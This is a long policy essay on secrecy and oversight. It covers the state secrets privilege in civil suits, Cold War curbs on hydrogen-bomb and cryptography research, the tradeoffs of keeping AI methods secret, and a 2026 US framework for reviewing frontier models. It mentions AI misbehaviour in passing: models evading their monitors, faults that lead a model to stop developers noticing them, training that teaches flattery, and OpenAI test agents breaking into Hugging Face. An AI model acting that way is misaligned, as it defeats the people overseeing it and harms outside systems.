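Judges regularly handle classified evidence in criminal trials. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with "graymail", in which defendants threatened to reveal secrets unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Under the act, a defendant must tell the court before trial which classified information he expects to reveal. The judge decides what the defendant may use, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one. The government can then offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or a written admission of the relevant facts. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. Defense lawyers usually obtain security clearances and read the material in a secure room.

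If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still forbids disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges. The judge may instead dismiss only some of them or decide a disputed point against the government. Officials therefore have to choose between protecting the secret and continuing the prosecution, which gives them a reason to write a useful summary.

The act does not apply to civil lawsuits, where the government is often the defendant and benefits when a case is dismissed. In *Reynolds*, the widows argued that the government should face the same choice in civil cases. Vinson answered that a government that prosecutes someone has a duty to see justice done, whereas in a civil case it is "a defendant only on terms to which it has consented". His answer explains why the government need not lose every civil case in which it withholds evidence, but not why it should win.

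Judges in civil cases may read secret evidence privately, but they don't have to. The Justice Department argues that they must not read it once they are satisfied that the privilege applies. Even judges who do look might not see the original records. In *Fazaga*, the judges read classified declarations describing the evidence. The reliability of such declarations depends on the agency that writes them, and the CIA gave the Justice Department false descriptions of its interrogations.

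Lawyers with security clearances could challenge an agency's account. They have represented Guantánamo prisoners for years in habeas corpus cases (civil suits over the legality of detention), so the practice is workable. But the executive decides who gets access. When Al-Haramain's case returned to the trial court, officials found two of the charity's lawyers suitable for clearances, then refused to show them the document because they had no need to know. Courts are also unwilling to review clearance decisions, as a Florida judge confirmed in a June 2026 case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026).

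### Should judges defer?

The best argument for deference is that a judge cannot reliably tell which facts matter to an enemy. A squadron's name may look harmless to a lawyer but be valuable to an intelligence officer who already knows the related facts. Withholding too much may do one plaintiff an injustice, but disclosure cannot be undone. The Justice Department adds that even a judge's private reading of the material is risky, quoting an appeals court's statement that judges need not "play with fire". The argument is strong for an AI project, because few judges could tell whether a training record would help a rival, and one careless exhibit might disclose a method that took years to develop.

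The department also argues that secrecy can make a trial unfair to the government. If the FBI cannot reveal why it investigated someone, a court may hear only the accuser's version. Monteilh's recantation makes this a practical concern, although he is now a doubtful witness for either side.

These arguments support caution in releasing evidence, but they are much weaker reasons for a judge not to read it. Judges on the surveillance court already read some of the government's most sensitive secrets. The worst leaks from the atomic and surveillance programs came from Klaus Fuchs and Edward Snowden, who both worked inside them. A judge who lacks technical knowledge could appoint an expert with a security clearance, just as judges appoint experts in ordinary cases. If the judge reads the evidence privately, the plaintiff cannot correct the government's mistakes, but the judge would probably catch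 a claim of privilege made only to avoid embarrassment.

Whether Congress could require such a procedure depends partly on where the privilege comes from. The Justice Department says it is rooted in the President's constitutional powers. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that supported the plaintiffs in *Fazaga*, contends that judges created it as common law, which Congress can change. The Supreme Court has left the question open, but said in *Fazaga* that Congress would at least have to use clear language. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter drafted a bill in 2008 to regulate the privilege. Fisher testified in favor of the bill in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, but it never became law.

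### A lawsuit against a secret AI system

Suppose a government AI project builds a model to find foreign agents, and a federal agency uses it to screen travelers. The model wrongly flags a Chicago shipping broker as a member of a smuggling ring. Officers detain her at the airport, her bank closes her accounts after a government warning, and her business fails. Months later, a newspaper quotes an unnamed official saying that the agency relies on a secret model. She sues for compensation and for an order correcting her record.

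She first needs a law that lets her sue. The Supreme Court has made it nearly impossible to claim damages from individual officials for constitutional violations in national security work, which is why Berzon's court dismissed those claims in *Fazaga*. Congress lets people sue the government itself for some wrongs, but generally not for harm caused by officials' policy judgments, and officials would say that using the model was such a judgment. A statute creating a right to sue over harm from the project's systems would solve this problem, but after Al-Haramain's defeat, it would have to waive the government's immunity explicitly.

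The broker must next establish standing. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, she has already suffered a concrete harm, but she must connect it to the model. The government will neither confirm nor deny that the model exists, and a judge may find one anonymous quotation too weak a basis for the case. To get an order against future screening, she must also show that the model is likely to flag her again. A duty to notify people after a secret system had contributed to a serious decision against them would give her evidence connecting her harm to the model. The notice could be delayed where it would spoil an investigation. A looser standing test would also help, such as the lower court's test in *Clapper*, which asked only whether future surveillance was reasonably likely.

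If she gets past standing, she can ask for evidence in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records. She requests the model's output about her, the data it used and the results of its accuracy tests. Some of these records may be gone unless someone ordered the project to keep them. The government offers to let her question the agents who detained her, much as the Air Force offered the surviving crew. Unlike the crew, who had seen the engine burn, the agents saw only a warning on a screen. Only the technical records could explain the mistake, and even then an expert might have to run the model again.

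The secretary of war then claims the privilege. The claim is plausible, since foreign agents might learn from accuracy tests how to avoid detection. Under *Reynolds*, the judge may accept it after reading a declaration from the department, and the broker's great need for the records cannot change the result. If the judge had to read the records with a cleared expert and order a substitute where possible, the government might have to give the broker one sentence saying that the system confused her with someone who has a similar name. That sentence would reveal nothing about the model's weights or training methods, and it might be enough for her to win the case.

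Without a substitute, the government asks the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that she cannot prove what the model did, that the government cannot explain its real reasons for detaining her without revealing secrets, and that any trial would risk exposing the program. If the judge followed the *Jeppesen* majority, the third argument could end the case even if she had strong public evidence. Under the appeals court's vacated *Fazaga* ruling, the second argument would succeed only if the judge read the secret evidence and found that the government had a winning defense.

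Congress could also revive the trial judge's approach in *Reynolds*. When the government withholds essential evidence, the court would treat the disputed fact as proven and award damages. The broker would be paid without the model being disclosed. However, people whom the model had never harmed might bring false claims that the government could not rebut. Requiring a judge to check the records privately before awarding damages would reduce that risk, and the government could still withhold them from the plaintiff and the public.

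## Where classified work ends and open research begins

Scientists outside the government can make dangerous discoveries. A government that wanted to keep AI methods secret might therefore try to restrict research it neither paid for nor owned. The outside safety researchers who could check its project would be among the first affected. In the late 1970s, US officials tried to restrict outsiders' work on hydrogen bombs and cryptography, and mostly failed in both cases.

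### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had never held a security clearance. Over six months he worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb by reading public sources, touring weapons plants with official permission and interviewing employees. In February 1979 the editors sent his draft to the Energy Department to check the facts. The department replied that much of the article was secret nuclear information, or Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued to stop publication.

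In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in March. As far as he knew, it was the first order of its kind in the country's history. The government had argued that facts from public sources can become secret when combined. Warren accepted that assembling them took skill, and he also found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public record. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and many capable scientists, but he thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

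The judge based his decision on a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This reasoning weighs a certain harm against a catastrophic one but leaves out how likely the catastrophe is. A judge who applied it to AI could suppress almost any paper that a government expert called dangerous.

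Warren also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right about the bomb, since nobody disputed that it worked. But debates about an AI model's safety are often about technical details, such as what its developers tested and how.

The government's case collapsed over the next six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Energy Department classified their letter, but newspapers printed it anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren ruled that officials had declassified them by mistake and that this did not make them public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*., his opinion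 was classified, and the magazine's staff could not get permission to read it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

The Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on October 1, 1979, without ruling on the merits, so no higher court has decided whether the Constitution lets the government treat a private person's deductions from public sources as Restricted Data. AI has no category equivalent to Restricted Data, but Judge Warren added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute. His ruling does not bind other judges, though government lawyers would have good reason to cite it if someone were about to publish the methods behind a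 secret model.

### Cryptographers and secrecy orders

The NSA had little outside competition in cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key in private. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that its conferences and journals might violate the rules on exporting weapons, which also covered cryptography. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency said he had acted on his own. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman waited for lawyers' approval before mailing thousands of requested copies of their paper on what became the RSA cipher. Hellman still took part in a conference that October, and presented his students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the legal risk.

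The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the agency a stronger tool. The patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications, and if an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The order applies even if the inventor has had no government funding or contact with the government. It lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

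In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, received one for a voice scrambler. Davida's chancellor protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Secrecy orders apply only to people who apply for a patent, so they don't cover an AI researcher who posts a paper online without applying for one.

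Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, but many published without asking, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use.

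Public research later produced the encryption that protects online banking. British government mathematicians had discovered the same methods by 1974, but their agency kept the work secret until 1997, so the public got nothing from it. Strong public encryption must also have made some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read, but nobody outside the agency can say how many or how much they mattered.

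### The 1985 rule and its exceptions

Officials next worried that the Soviet Union was taking technology from American universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences study concluded that open scientific communication contributed only a little to the losses. President Reagan then adopted a general rule in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

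The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It requires such results to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the research, and each agency must decide whether to do so before it awards a grant or contract. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a "milestone". The rule is valuable mainly because an official who wants to stop publication must formally classify the research rather than informally pressure a professor.

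The directive, however, covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which include much of the work on frontier models. It also allows restrictions that a statute provides for. Even at the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that the administration could use to reassert control. The directive protects outside AI researchers' freedom to publish what they find but gives them no right to see a model.

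The Pentagon repeated the rule in 2008, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reported, and again in 2010. The directive apparently still stands in 2026. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* calls it "still-current" but says its premise, that open universities are an advantage rather than a weakness, is under pressure.

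The new restrictions mostly limit whom researchers may work with, not what they may publish. In January the Department of War announced automated vetting and more spot checks of the fundamental research it funds, according to Edwards (2026), in *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*. In July the National Science Foundation said it would stop funding research done with organizations on several government blacklists, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). In August the department gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign ties or risk their federal funding. Its list of suspect institutions had grown to 130, most of them Chinese, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). Congress had already barred the department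 from funding fundamental research with those institutions, so this restriction fits the directive's exception for statutes. By October universities were cutting ties to comply, according to Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

AI is among the fields that the government most wants to protect. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, released in August 2026, calls for continuous monitoring of the research that agencies fund, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. The strategy also tightens limits on passing AI know-how to China, as AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* notes. Chinese researchers publish a great deal of AI research, so such limits would make it harder for safety researchers in the two countries to check each other's work.

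The spread of "controlled unclassified information" is a less visible threat to the 1985 rule. A 2010 executive order created this label for material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The label now covers more than a hundred categories, and an agency can apply it without finding that disclosure would damage national security. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, observed that the concept has blurred the distinctions in the 1985 directive. A university that tests a model under a contract that puts the results in one of these categories could need the agency's permission to publish them, even though they are unclassified.

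### What AI secrecy would protect, and what it would cost

Whether AI information should be secret depends on how it would help a rival and what outsiders could do with it. The main kinds of information differ considerably in both respects. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as planning a cyberattack. Alignment methods are techniques for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

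| Item | What disclosure would give a rival | What secrecy would cost safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, with safeguards that the rival could remove | Outsiders could not study the model's internal workings, though they could still test its behavior through a monitored connection |
| Training methods | A cheaper route to a similar model, including knowledge of which approaches fail | Outsiders could not tell whether training had rewarded deception or other bad habits |
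| Capability evaluations | A measure of the project's progress, and sometimes techniques for getting more out of a model | The public could not prepare for new dangers, and nobody outside could notice that a test was missing |
| Descriptions of failures | Ways to attack the model until its developers fix it, and some clues to its design | Other developers would repeat the mistake, and officials could play it down |
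| Alignment methods | A more reliable model, which is also a more useful one | Fewer people would look for flaws in the methods, and rivals would build models that are harder to control |
| Safety cases | Little, if the developers remove details of methods and defenses | The people who wrote the argument, and their superiors, would be the only ones to judge it |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for weights, because a rival gains so much from them and outsiders can do useful tests without holding a copy. Even monitored access carries some risk, since a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them. Secrecy is hardest to justify for safety cases. A project could publish the main argument and leave out the details of its defenses, much as the Energy Department wanted *The Progressive* to do with its article on the hydrogen bomb.

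Unlike weapon designs, alignment methods can benefit a country when its rival has them. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the coded locks the United States was fitting to nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to use similar ones. An American government that feared losing control of AI would have the same reason to want a Chinese project to know how to control its models.

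A classified project cannot always share a technique's safety benefit without also sharing a way to make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Researchers developed the technique largely to make AI follow human intentions. In 2022 an OpenAI team reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique became a foundation of ChatGPT. An official assessing it in advance would have had to describe it as both a safety method and a way to build a better product.

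If the government had classified the technique, rivals would have gone without a valuable method for a while. Researchers at other organizations would also have been unable to examine it, and some of them later found that it can teach models to tell people what they want to hear.

Evaluations raise a similar problem. To find out how much a model can do, testers search for the instructions and software tools that make it perform best. Publishing these would give rivals a better system, but if testers publish only the score, other scientists cannot repeat the test. Similarly, a report on how a model evaded its monitors would help other developers watch for the same trick, but it would also reveal how the monitors work.

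Delay can resolve some of these conflicts. Researchers who find a security hole in commercial software commonly tell the manufacturer first and wait a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. An AI project could treat many of its failures the same way. The ordinary classification system, with its 25-year rule, doesn't work like this. Delay would not help with training methods that stay valuable for years, or with flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

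### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published the best-known argument that secrecy would itself make AI dangerous. His 2025 essay for the group, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is mainly about companies working with the White House, but its argument applies at least as well to a government AI project.

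He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expected the developers of AGI to wait longer, because they would fear public alarm, competitors and being shut down. They could also hide the work more easily than past projects could, since their own AI systems would do much of the research and few people would need to know. A few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the latest models were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

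That group would be prone to groupthink. Its members would have approved the training methods and would not want to believe that they had taken huge risks. They could bring in outside experts, but would hesitate because each new person might leak. Nobody outside the group could criticize the safety case.

Kokotajlo thought these conditions especially dangerous because some faults lead a model to prevent its developers from noticing and fixing them. In a system more capable than its developers, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. He concluded that secret training would most likely produce a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believed to be safe. His probabilities for different outcomes are not much use, since they add up to 95 percent and include two categories he never defined, but the reasoning about reviewers does not depend on them. If a fault is hard to see, the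 chance of catching it depends heavily on how many people look and how differently they think.

Kokotajlo had once believed that openness would only intensify the race, and his proposals would still keep much secret, including the model weights. Once a model passed certain tests, its developer would publish how the developer's best internal systems performed. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use, to look for faults and work on alignment. The developer would publish a safety case and keep it up to date, and employees could criticize it in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem. He said he was less sure of these particular measures than of the general argument.

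### Would openness help rivals too much?

The most direct objection is that sharing all this information would speed up competitors. Kokotajlo replied that China would learn most of it by spying anyway, and cited Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a precedent. He added that the arguments in a safety case would not help China race faster.

That comparison covers only a rival with good spies. Germany and Japan would have learned a great deal from publication. Today, a smaller American company or a foreign laboratory without an intelligence service behind it could also learn much from published results. Competitors who see proof that something is possible know where to look and can raise money more easily. Kokotajlo's answer depends on his belief that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what they hear. If he is right, openness does little harm, but it would do a lot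 if a published result persuaded a hesitant government to spend another hundred billion dollars. Nobody has good evidence on how rivals would respond, and their response probably varies from one result to another.

Misuse by outsiders is a smaller worry, because a project could monitor ten thousand known researchers, limit how much each of them used the model, and inspect a sample of their work, which it could not do with millions of anonymous customers.

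### Could cleared experts do the job?

Defenders of secrecy can also reply that review does not have to be public. The government could give outside scientists security clearances and let them examine everything, including the weights and training methods that no public process would reveal. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this view. When its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, colleagues inside the project did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But they could rely on well-tested laws of physics, and Kokotajlo points out that there are no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

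In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, and the NSA reviewed it in secret. The cipher resisted a method of attack that the reviewers and IBM's designers already knew and that academics would not publish until about 1990. But its key was so short that a fast enough machine could try every possibility, as Diffie and Hellman said publicly in 1977. The government kept the standard, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

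The secret reviewers knew more than the outsiders about one danger but were less willing to discuss another, the short key. The NSA could calculate the effect of a short key as well as anyone, but it also had an interest in being able to read messages. Cleared experts in an AI project would have a similar conflict of interest if they depended on the project for access and future work.

A well-designed panel of cleared reviewers whom the project did not choose could reduce this problem, but the panel would still be small and would work out of public view. Government testers could fill part of the gap if they reported publicly, as Britain's AI institute does, but the US testing center has halted its public reports.

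A recent accident shows some of what independent investigators add. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR examined how the agents had worked together and what they seemed to be trying to achieve.

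The outside investigators could not replace OpenAI's inquiry, since they needed the company's records. But their reports gave readers something to compare with OpenAI's own account, which the company had good reason to make favorable. Other developers could also learn from the reports what to guard against. If the agents had belonged to a secret government project, Hugging Face might still have noticed the break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible, and the officials who had approved the test would probably have handled any investigation.

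## The secret US framework of 2026 for reviewing AI models

The US government has no known project to build frontier models, but since June 2026 it has been arranging to review private companies' models before release, under rules it refuses to publish. This review framework is the closest existing case to a secret government AI project. It should be easier to oversee than a state laboratory, because private companies own the models and employ the researchers, and their executives can tell reporters that a review took place. Even so, members of Congress have had to ask in open letters how the framework works.

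### What the executive order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a test for AI models and a framework for reviewing the most capable ones.

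The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, develop the process together. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

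Officials share these assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model scored. Most of the system is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a company cannot opt out of the assessment. The NSA would presumably need a company's help to test an unreleased model, but it could test any model already on the market.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Early access is sensible because it lets a power company or a bank use the model to find and repair its own weak points before criminals get it. But early access is also commercially valuable, so it matters who chooses the partners and how. In the framework's text, the 30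 days fall before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait considerably longer.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop officials from using powers that other laws give them. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that objected to being designated could not sue on the basis of the order itself.

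On June 5, Trump issued a companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. It directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also directs several agencies to help companies secure their data centers, possibly through joint testing and research. Systems agencies adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed similar assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

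Memorandum 11 also gives the government leverage over the companies it asks to volunteer for review. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). No public evidence shows that officials have threatened a company's contracts for declining a review, but a company that hopes to sell AI to the Pentagon would have to consider that they might.

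### Eighteen days without Anthropic's models

On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to MeriTalk, the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It led to the suspension of both models worldwide, including for Americans. An undisclosed group of trusted partners later regained access to Mythos 5, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

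The fullest account of these events is Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that was suing for records about the framework. It draws in part on the complaint in another company's lawsuit against the government, so the report of a ninety-minute deadline comes from parties with a reason to make officials look high-handed. The suspension is not in doubt, since the Congressional Research Service also describes it. Protect Democracy says the bureau had never used export-control authority to control access to a model before.

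The suspension came ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials used a different law, so they did not contradict the wording of his order, but the practical result for Anthropic was the same as losing a license.

In late June, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next models to partners the government had vetted. There was no public order, so nobody outside could read the terms or challenge them in court. OpenAI agreed while its competitor's models were still under export controls, so it is hard to judge how free its choice was. According to Forlini (2026), the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

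### The testing center stops publishing

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave the public some independent information about AI models. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. It had published some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

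Later in June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded with a letter to the administration, which his office (2026) released on June 30. He argued that publishing such findings "benefits future researchers and nurtures the entire research ecosystem".

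The center was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think that closer ties to the President could bring the center more money and attention. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Outsiders would be more likely to notice such interference if the reports were public.

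The public reports were never a complete check on American companies. The center's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing test results, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and they did not cover every frontier developer. But the reports gave outside researchers a government measurement to compare with companies' own claims. No one is known to have classified the center's work. According to the reported instruction, officials stopped it because of an order that called for a separate, classified test.

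### A framework that only some companies have seen

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the finished version with invited companies, which also included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Semafor reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework.

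The main provisions leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed at the meetings, who said the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

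One provision of interest to safety researchers would limit employees' access to a model during its review, which seems to mean that a company could not freely use its own unreleased system. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that many earlier proposals for governing AI neglected such internal use. The risk is real, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing that involved an unreleased model. But the restriction starts late if companies submit only nearly finished models, and it is unclear from the leak who would check the logs.

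The framework stayed secret only briefly, whereas the NSA's surveillance program stayed hidden for four years. It was a shallow secret from the start because Trump had publicly ordered the framework and set a deadline, so reporters knew what to ask for and when. But they obtained only a summary from people who had attended a briefing, and it doesn't cover what officials may do if a model alarms them.

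The public also learns little about how officials apply the framework. According to CBS News, neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or even disclose that one took place. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He was describing a review of his own company's product, and the government released no findings to compare with his account.

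### The classified test and the withheld framework

Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When reporters asked about the framework in August, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official in effect conceded that the administration was choosing to withhold it, which the order allowed because nothing in it requires publication. By late October the government had changed its position. In response to a lawsuit over the text, it claimed that releasing the seven-page framework could gravely damage national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

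The classified test makes it easier to withhold the unclassified rules. The framework applies to covered frontier models, and only the NSA's classified process determines which models those are. A critic who complains that "state-of-the-art" has no definition cannot tell whether officials failed to write one or put it in the classified benchmark. An official who does not want to explain why one company's model needed a review and another's did not can answer that the threshold is classified, which may be true even if the real reason is pressure from a competitor.

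Officials could fairly easily publish the procedures and leave the threshold and the test questions in a classified annex. Companies and legislators would still learn which office makes each decision, how long it has and whether anyone can appeal.

### Questions from Congress

The Congressional Research Service raised several problems on July 9, before the framework was finished. Trump's order did not define a covered frontier model or make clear which organizations should do the technical work of building the benchmark. Large developers might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also store sensitive details about many companies' models in its computer systems, which would make those systems a target for spies. The researchers suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law.

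They also noted that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated. The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies share information about software flaws. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for fiscal 2027, so Congress had no budget request to question.

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on August 3, asking it to explain within 30 days its policy on limiting access to advanced models. MeriTalk reports that they wanted an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". They argued that a "black-box" process would push customers toward Chinese models, because nobody could predict when Washington might cut off an American one. They also wanted a public framework set by statute. No reply has become public.

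Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and one of the Gang of Eight. He may have received classified briefings on the benchmark, but he could not have shared their contents with companies or voters. Officials could also argue that helping companies test commercial products is not an intelligence activity they must report to his committee. He asked in an open letter, which suggests that he did not get a usable answer through his position.

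In October two Democratic senators sent another letter, this time asking how far industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question was reasonable, because three of the companies under review had commented on the draft while most legislators had not seen it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency. Nolan reports that she has argued this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency would not guarantee openness, since the testing center that stopped publishing is also a civilian agency, but it would have a weaker case for keeping its ordinary procedures secret.

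As of December 2026, the White House is not known to have released the framework. It has disclosed more about a separate voluntary safety accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September. Officials from his new Super Intelligence Force met the companies to set deadlines, which the White House announced. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have their boards review compliance by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

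### Critics on the right and the left

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and said it was more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, said that a rulebook only tech companies can read does not work.

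Whether the system amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses a review. The clause in Trump's order and the exclusion of open models suggest that a company could refuse without consequences, but the suspension of Anthropic's models and the contract provision in Memorandum 11 suggest that refusing could harm its business. The text of the framework might settle the question, or at least show whether officials have promised not to punish a refusal.

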